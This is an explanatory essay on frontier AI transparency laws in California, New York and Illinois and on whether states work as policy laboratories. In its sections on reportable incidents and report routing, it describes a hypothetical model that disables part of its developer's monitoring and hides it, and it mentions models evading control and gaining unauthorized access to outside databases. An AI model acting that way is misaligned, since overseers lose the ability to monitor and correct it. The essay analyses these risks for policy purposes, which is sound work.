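# States as laboratories for frontier AI transparency requirements

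## The state laws and the idea of states as laboratories

In the United States, the phrase "laboratories of democracy" refers to the idea that a state can try a new law within its own borders while other states and the national government watch the results and decide whether to copy it. Much of the debate about state AI laws draws on this idea. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most powerful AI systems, while Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The state laws require the largest AI developers to publish documents on how they guard against catastrophe and to notify a state agency of certain serious incidents.

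The image of states as laboratories goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had barred anyone from making ice for sale without a certificate from a state commission, and the majority struck the law down under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Brandeis, joined by Justice Harlan Stone, wrote that it was a happy feature of the federal system that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose ..." for new social and economic measures "without risk to the rest of the country". Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) points out the irony that the most famous defense of state experiments comes from the losing side of a case. The Court never overruled the majority's decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company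 v. Liebmann*, later decisions that recognize broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it.

Brandeis did not claim that the Oklahoma law was wise. Some businessmen during the Depression wanted certificates like Oklahoma's for any industry with too much capacity, and Brandeis wrote of their proposal, "Whether that view is sound nobody knows." He acknowledged that the remedy might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. But he argued that judges should be slow to forbid a trial, because people had also once called flying impossible and trial and error had proved them wrong.

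That argument is about whether states may experiment, and it leaves open how anyone outside Oklahoma would learn from the result. Later users of the phrase added that one state tries a rule, others see what happens, and the nation adopts or avoids it. Any of these steps can fail. The rule has to be in force, and companies have to obey it, before there is any result to see. Outsiders then have to be able to see the result, which is easy for the price of ice and much harder for a confidential report about an AI model. Somebody in Congress or a federal agency also has to use what the state has learned. Brandeis's dissent claims the power to experiment for both "the States and the Nation", and does not require the nation to wait for the states.

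### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It went well beyond disclosure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill's requirements included safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties that rose with the cost of the computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's office announced that July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he had rebuilt another bill, SB 53, on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

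Legislators narrowed SB 53 again before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In 2026, the law proved too narrow to cover events that many people would have expected it to cover, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

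New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's law than it does now. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with a set of agreed amendments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how these amendments removed the ban on release, cut the penalties to a tenth and adopted most of California's definitions. Hochul signed them into law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Because of these changes, summaries of the New York law disagree. Under the superseded text, which Counsel Stack still carries, developers report incidents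 to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, whereas under the amended law they report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 despite a White House executive order against state AI laws. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the US AI market at roughly 40 percent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three laws as versions of one template.

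In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the governor's office released what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These changes may soon make it hard to isolate the effects of SB 53.

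### What the laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois statutes share their main definitions almost word for word. California's enacted text is in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. New York's is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

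A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Running continuously, 100,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would pass that threshold in about twelve days. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to train one. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

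Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

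A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is narrower than its name suggests. Four things qualify:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
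- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone coming to harm. Most near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, therefore fall below the reporting threshold. If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and no one gets hurt, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the state. The side-by-side chart in Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* includes loss of property among the harms that make a loss of control reportable, but the enacted text does not. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, under which stolen weights count if they lead to property damage.

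### What developers must do

The statutes mainly require each large frontier developer to write a safety framework (which they call a "frontier AI framework") explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must publish the framework, review it at least once a year, and follow it.

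None of the three laws sets a level of safety. The developer writes its own standard, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The obvious weakness of these laws is that a developer may also rewrite its standard. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't need approval.

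When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must give basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may include all this in the "system card" that companies already tend to publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-related material if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk break the law unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

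| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research exempt | Same as California |
| What they publish | Safety framework, transparency reports | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the audit report |
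| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
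| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Public list of large developers | None | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State's yearly incident summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The codified provision, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), confirms the 72 hours and the law's effective date of 1 January 2027. California's fifteen-day period starts on "discovering" the incident, with no mention of reasonable belief, so a developer there has more room to investigate before the period begins.

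From 2027, Illinois requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the state and report incidents. From 2028, the developer must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The audit is the only provision in the three laws that requires independent verification, meaning a check of a developer's safety claims by a qualified body that the developer does not control. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and examines the company's internal controls. It reports whether the company has substantially complied, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good.

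The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the two other statutes allow each state's attorney general to seek these penalties only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has the same legal duty to report a critical safety incident, but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to do so.

All three legislatures planned for a federal rule. In California, Cal OES may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least equivalent, and a developer that follows it then meets the state's reporting duty. New York has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts)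 it.

### One report's way through SB 53

How much people outside the company can learn about this depends on the route the information takes. In a hypothetical case, engineers at a large frontier developer find in March that a model switched off part of the company's monitoring and hid the fact during an ordinary internal coding task, when nobody was testing for such behavior.

The company's own staff first decide whether the event is reportable. No one was hurt, so it can qualify only as deception, and then only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If they conclude that it qualifies, the company has fifteen days to send Cal OES a report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The statute does not require the company to explain the cause or the repair. The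 company may amend the report if it learns more.

Cal OES must then review the report. Cal OES and the attorney general may, but need not, send the report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section matches the enacted bill on all of these points.

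Cal OES routinely shares incident information outside the agency only in a yearly summary. Beginning on 1 January 2027, it must give the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The March incident might appear there as one unit in a total or as an example of some category. Because the law covers so few companies, even a small descriptive detail could identify the company involved, which may lead Cal OES to say little.

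Under SB 53, a large frontier developer also sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public records exemption covers these summaries too, and the yearly report does not have to mention them, so the statute gives the public no way to learn what is in them. New York's law expressly lets the state share such summaries with other governmental bodies, while the sharing clause in SB 53 lists only incident reports and reports from employees. Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the attorney general, who must write an anonymized summary of their reports each year.

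California will therefore have two kinds of record. Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports in their own words. Incident reports stay confidential, and outsiders see only a summary.

### How many developers the laws cover

SB 53 covers a handful of companies, though published counts differ. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates about five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article says the law's computing threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would mean the law covers no one. That cannot be right if *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer, is correct that OpenAI and xAI were by then publicly known to have trained models above the threshold. Other companies may have done so without it being public, so two is a minimum.

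The computing threshold is hard to check from outside because developers do not have to publish how many operations a training run took. Outsiders have to infer the number from limited information about hardware and training time. The legal total also includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning after the main run, as well as models that a company has started to train but never released, and outsiders know least about those. The revenue test is simpler, and because it counts affiliates' revenue, a laboratory inside a big technology company easily meets it.

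The number will probably grow. *SB 53 FAQs* put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, a large sum for a start-up but a small one for a large technology company. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that more models will cross the threshold as computing advances, and notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. It cannot make the changes itself. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition directly, and some explainers still describe the law that way.

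Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should remove some of the guesswork about how many companies have the heaviest duties. Until then, five to eight is a reasonable working estimate.

### Four kinds of evidence

Brandeis didn't need to define "experiment", because the case was about whether Oklahoma was allowed to run one. Anyone who wants Congress to learn from these laws has to say what would count as a result. Four kinds of evidence matter, and a law can easily do well on one and badly on another. For example, a law might cost little to comply with but change nothing, or it might reveal alarming incidents without preventing any.

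Evidence on workability and cost shows whether companies and agencies can carry out the law and how much they spend doing so. New York will produce some of this evidence as a side effect of how it funds its program. It charges large frontier developers proportional shares of the program's operating costs, so the total charges will show how much the state spends on administration.

Evidence on incidents shows what AI systems have done and how often. One example will be the number of critical safety incidents in the first Cal OES summary. What that number means will depend on the definition above, because a zero could result from safe models, a high threshold or companies not reporting incidents.

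Evidence on developer practice shows whether companies behave differently because of the law. If a company revises its framework and drops a test that it used to run before each release, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification, so readers can compare the two versions. But the California legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A framework on a company's website in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the company published it because of the law.

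Evidence of the law's effect on safety is the kind most people want and by far the hardest to get. It would have to show that the law made a catastrophe less likely. A good example would be records showing that a company was about to release a model and held it back only because its framework, now enforceable, required a safeguard that was not ready. A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year without the law and 1 percent with it. The probability of a year without a catastrophe would then be 98 percent without the law and 99 percent with it, so an observer would learn almost nothing from such a year about whether the law had reduced the risk.

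## The case that state disclosure laws supply the evidence Congress lacks

Supporters of the state laws argue that Congress knows too little about frontier models to write good rules for them, and that the least risky way to learn more is to make developers disclose what they know. They rarely claim that SB 53 makes AI safe. Brookings describes California's path this way: "Start with structured transparency and build the evidence base needed for future regulation". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

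*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report on which Senator Wiener based SB 53, gives the fullest version of the argument. It endorses no particular bill, but it recommends several kinds of what it calls evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that a legislature adopts partly to find something out.

### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that frontier laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks, and that outsiders see little of it. Bommasani and colleagues make this claim and cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on how much they disclosed. Developers averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on the steps they take to reduce risk, and 15 percent on the effects of their models after release. The premise is strongest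 for test results. It is weaker for real-world harm because, as they acknowledge, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a problem.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also discusses the problem of timing, which it calls the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities, or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The California report had a recent example of how quickly the evidence could change. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people build weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added them to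 Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

State disclosure laws seem like a way to get the evidence Congress lacks because they impose little burden and are easy to repeal. A developer that tests its models already has most of the information it must publish, and it wouldn't have to redesign anything if a state repealed the requirement. However, these advantages are easy to overstate.

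Bommasani and colleagues note that openness can conflict with security and competition, and a company cannot take back a detail once rivals or attackers have read it. Their first lesson from history is that early choices tend to last. Because New York and Illinois share California's definitions, any mistake in SB 53's list of reportable incidents is now in three statutes.

The last premise is that somebody will use the facts. Legislators can leave a risk alone or loosen the rules if disclosures show that developers already manage it well, and tighten the rules if disclosures show gaps. Under "trust but verify," the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they understand the technology best, and then has someone independent check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues state that transparency is a means to accountability and is often insufficient without such checks.

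A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the quality of the disclosures. Suppose there is a one in four chance that frontier models pose a danger that would cause $60 billion in losses, and that a strict rule costing $10 billion would prevent all of them. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $15 billion, compared with $10 billion for passing the rule now. Now suppose that a disclosure law costs $100 million, never raises a false alarm, and always reveals a real danger in time to pass the strict rule. The expected cost falls to $2.6 billion, because the country pays for the strict rule only if the danger is real.

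If the disclosures reveal a real danger only half the time, the expected cost rises to about $8.9 billion. If they reveal it less than roughly 41 percent of the time, passing the strict rule at once is cheaper. Disclosure still beats doing nothing if it reveals the danger only one time in a hundred. The argument for disclosure is therefore very strong against having no law, but much less secure against a stricter one.

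In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes the California Report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown, and concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient" for a national rule.

### The historical cases

Bommasani and colleagues support their argument with three long case studies and three short ones.

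The internet is their example of a missed opportunity. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned early on about its weak security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network it was too late to change its basic design.

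Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public the companies stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "Doubt is our product". Federal regulation in 1966 required a single line of warning on each pack. Lobbyists had fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packages, and the weak federal rule then preempted tougher state efforts. Defenders of state AI laws find this part of the history most useful because it shows a national rule cutting off state trials before anyone could learn from them.

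The energy case is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. The industry publicly called such projections speculative. The authors conclude that outside assessment could have given policymakers the evidence decades earlier. They also cite the Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent of world output a year and that inaction would cost 5 percent or more.

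Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts are more encouraging examples, in which regulation improved safety while the industries thrived. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government required seat belts in all new cars from 1968. The authors say society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

These cases are good evidence that companies may hide what they know, but they give less support to the remedy California chose. In none of the six did a disclosure law produce facts that legislators then used to write a better rule. (State laws on chemical releases come closer and are covered below.) The three successes are all direct requirements, such as government approval of a pesticide or a limit on the height of a stair.

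The tobacco and energy cases support independent verification at least as much as disclosure. A tobacco company in 1954 could have published a summary of its risk assessment in its own words and left out the damaging studies. SB 53 offers some protection against this by forbidding materially false statements and shielding whistleblowers, but the legislature removed the independent audits that would have let an outsider inspect a company's files.

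The paper acknowledges limits to these comparisons. It does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and it points out that many AI developers have published safety frameworks voluntarily. It also notes that a state can enforce a building code within its borders, but computing crosses those borders, and that people can choose to wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

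### What supporters say after the first year

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) returned to the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a November paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. *Trust but Verify* says that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become "serious, documented concerns". Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

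The evidence changed a great deal in a single year, which is good support for the premise about timing but poor support for the claim that state law produces the evidence. California's SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems in 2026, so the public could have learned of them without the law.

Ziosi and colleagues draw lessons mostly about putting the law into practice. California has to decide which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Another state or a federal agency could use these findings now. They are more tentative about the larger claim that the law supplies evidence for Congress, which after a year is still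 a claim about what the law could do. They write that "California's experiment" in governing frontier AI "can offer real-world evidence" for federal policy.

Some of the people making this case have helped design or carry out the policy, or have gone to work for companies it regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California Report, contributed to the 2026 report and has since moved to Anthropic. Another of its writers now works at Cal OES, the agency that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. They know the subject unusually well as a result, but Congress would also benefit from an evaluation by people with less at stake.

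Support for the approach extends beyond those circles. In an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank generally wary of regulation, John Bailey credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. By his account, disclosure is useful even if Congress never learns anything from it, because a company that has promised to run a test can no longer drop it quietly. Confirming this would require finding a company that kept a costly commitment because the law made it binding.

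### What works, or what could pass?

The broadest comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It covers nine frameworks: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Four duties recur across them. A developer should have a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models, and act to reduce those risks. The frameworks differ more on scope. The European Union's AI Act applies basic duties to models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations and its heaviest duties to those at or above 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. The European code also covers harms that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

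CSIS describes the states as laboratories of democracy and argues that what they have tried should inform a federal law. It says the heaviest approaches "failed to gain traction", while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. The table below shows what happened to the main duties and when each first took effect in any state.

| Duty | What happened to it | First in force |
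|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Enacted in all three states | California, January 2026 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Enacted in all three states | California, January 2026 |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | In SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed; absent from later bills | Never |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | In New York's original bill; removed by amendment | Never |
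| Undergo independent audits | In SB 1047; removed from SB 53 and from New York's bill; kept in Illinois | Illinois, January 2028 |

No state has put a shutdown duty into effect, so nobody knows from state experience whether it would have been expensive, pointless or valuable. The same is true of the ban on risky releases, and will be true of mandatory audits until 2028. These duties failed because legislators or a governor would not adopt them, not because a state tested them and found that they didn't work.

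Political pressure appears to have shaped the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved toward transparency and away from liability partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS also attributes the loss of the audit duties in California and New York to industry opposition.

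Some of the discarded duties are under discussion again. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom, in a September 2026 order, asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. No state had tested a kill switch in the meantime, so if the idea looked unworkable in 2024 and worth studying in 2026, the change must have come from something other than a state's results.

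Congress can still learn from the survival of the lighter rules. A federal bill needs votes, so it helps to know which duties legislators in three large states could agree on and which ones companies fought hardest. Rules that match what companies already do are also likely to be workable, but the match makes it harder to show that the law changed anything. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator, and cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

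The agreement among nine frameworks also shouldn't count as nine separate findings, because people who have already persuaded one another tend to write similar rules whether or not the rules work. CSIS explains the convergence as coevolution, in which the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report and a vice chair of another working group on the same code.

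Audits may provide a better test, because Illinois and California are trying different versions of the same idea, which is much closer to what Brandeis had in mind. Besides Illinois's mandatory audits, Moses describes two California laws. One creates a voluntary tier of government-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and the other requires anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029. Lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning about the pitfalls, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

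### Do governments learn from one another?

Even good evidence from a state is of little use if other governments ignore it. The best general evidence that they pay attention comes from health policy. In 1997 Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gave states federal money to insure children in low-income families and let each state design much of its own program. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), the political scientist Craig Volden used the differences among these programs to test whether states copy what succeeds.

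For each year from 1998 to 2001, Volden paired every state with every other state and asked whether the first had changed its program to look more like the second's. He then tested which features of the second state made copying more likely. This is a stronger design than counting how many states adopt a law, because a law can spread through fashion or lobbying as easily as through learning. Volden found that states were more likely to imitate programs that had raised insurance coverage among poor children, and more likely to imitate states that resembled them in politics, population and budget.

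States do act as laboratories, at least under favorable conditions. Conditions were very favorable for health insurance because every state was pursuing the same goal and surveys showed officials what share of poor children had insurance. The state AI laws have no equivalent measure. Officials in another state can count published frameworks or reported incidents, but neither count shows how much safer the laws have made anyone.

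The programs also served different children, so if Ohio changed its rules and Indiana did not, a researcher could compare the two. California, New York and Illinois regulate the same handful of companies, which sell the same models everywhere. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that a pork producer can build separate pens to satisfy California, but no laboratory can afford a separate training run for each state. The blog raises this as an objection to state rules on how companies develop models. It has less force against disclosure rules, since a company can publish a document without retraining anything. But the effects of disclosure rules are still hard to measure, because once Illinois audits every large frontier developer, California will have no unaudited ones left for comparison.

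Volden's study also concerns states learning from other states. Congress has different incentives, and its record of using state results on emissions, chemicals and privacy is mixed enough to need separate treatment. The states in Volden's study had several years of results to learn from, but Congress would have to wait until at least 2028 for evidence from the first mandatory audits of frontier developers.

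## The case that state laws make poor experiments

Scholars of federalism doubted that states work as laboratories long before frontier AI existed. They questioned the incentives, since elected officials may have little reason to try anything risky, or may choose trials that are of no use to anyone else. They also questioned the method, since outsiders may not be able to draw conclusions from fifty states doing different things. The concern about incentives applies only partly to the AI laws, but the concern about method is unusually strong because the three states regulate the same few companies.

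### Why a state may prefer to wait

If a new law fails, only the state that tried it suffers the consequences, but if it works, every other state can copy it without having taken the risk. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, made this the standard objection to Brandeis. She argues that politicians who want to be re-elected will often do best to let another state go first and sort out the problems. Clowney describes the same imbalance in *Property in Law*.

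In an example with proportions from *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013), two identical states can try a kind of reform that has a one in three chance of working each time. Each trial costs $25 million. A reform that works is worth $100 million to each state that has it, and copying is free.

A state on its own would run a trial, since the expected benefit of $33.3 million exceeds the cost. But suppose state A has already decided to run one. A trial by state B then helps B only if B succeeds and A fails, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. B's expected benefit is $22.2 million, which is less than the cost, so B waits. But A could also copy B's success, so the second trial is worth $44.4 million to the two states together.

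| Expected net gain, $ million | State A | State B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tries, B waits and copies any success | 8.3 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Both try, and each can copy the other | 30.6 | 30.6 | 61.1 |

B gains four times as much by waiting as A gains by going first, so each state may hold back, hoping the other will go first. A federal grant of $3 million toward the second trial would change B's mind and leave the country $19.4 million better off. Rose-Ackerman suggested federal grants and prizes for this purpose. Clowney would instead give states copyright in the text of their statutes, so that imitators would have to pay.

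Galle and Leahy (2009), in *Laboratories of Democracy?*, largely agree with Rose-Ackerman. They conclude, as quoted in Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), that state and local governments left to themselves will innovate at "well below the socially optimal level", and that the trials that do take place probably produce worse information than the theory predicts. Galle and Leahy make an exception for governments that differ greatly from one another, because these have little to learn from their neighbors' trials and so little to gain by waiting.

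These arguments have more theory than evidence behind them. Clowney concedes that nobody can count the experiments that never happened, and lists rewards for going first, such as a national reputation. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, one of the few direct tests, covers state welfare reforms from 1978 to 2007. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, as Rose-Ackerman's argument would suggest. But governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, perhaps because a governor who expects to lose risks little by experimenting. Newsom does not fit the pattern on term limits, since he could not run for a third term yet vetoed the bolder SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53.

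States do not seem to be holding back on AI legislation. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer counted almost 50 AI-related bills pending in California and more than 130 measures in New York. One likely reason is that developers bear most of the cost of a disclosure law, and New York even charges them for its program's running costs. In the example above, B stops waiting once its own cost falls below $22.2 million. Free-riding may still explain why no state has tried politically risky duties, such as a ban on dangerous releases, but industry opposition explains this at least as well.

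### Why the states chose the same experiment

States learn little from another state's trial if the policy tested suits only that state. Callander and Harstad therefore model both whether a state experiments and which policy it tries. In their model, two states each pick a type of policy, such as a health reform that relies more or less on markets. Each state then decides whether to pay for a trial of its own policy, and afterward adopts either that policy or the other state's.

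Both states would do best if each tested a policy slightly closer to what the other prefers, so that both could use it if it succeeded. Left alone, moderately similar states instead move their trials away from what their neighbor wants, even past their own favorite policy. They do this to discourage the neighbor from copying the result, so that it has to run its own trial.

The incentives change if everyone expects the national government to impose a single policy later. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes the result as a tournament in which the state with the best results keeps its law and the others must adopt it. States may then experiment more, and choose policies nearer the center, to avoid having to adopt another state's law. Callander and Harstad find that the tournament can work better than leaving states alone only when a trial is more likely to fail than succeed,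 and that its advantage disappears as the number of states grows. If a trial has a one in three chance of success, the advantage is already gone with three states.

Other models differ on whether decentralization produces more policy experimentation. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, find that a national government usually runs at least as many local experiments as independent local governments would, and sometimes too many, because candidates for national office can place risky trials in districts whose votes they do not need. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that central control produces more innovation when local governments are alike or numerous, but that independence may produce more when there are several new policies to try. *Laboratories of Democracy*, an article in the *American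 Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, presents a model in which ambitious local politicians can introduce more varied policies than national politicians do.

Each model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions about the national government. Cai and Treisman deliberately assume that both levels of government have equally capable institutions, and acknowledge that a less efficient central government would shift the balance toward decentralization. Congress has enacted no frontier AI law, so their result is a poor guide to what Congress would do if the states did not legislate.

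One of Cai and Treisman's findings does fit the AI laws well. Governments acting separately tend to choose the same experiment, the one that looks most promising, whereas a central government would spread its trials over several. California, New York and Illinois all chose disclosure. In the two-state example, B's trial had value because B might succeed where A had failed. That will hardly ever happen if B enacts A's law and applies it to the same companies, so a second trial adds almost nothing.

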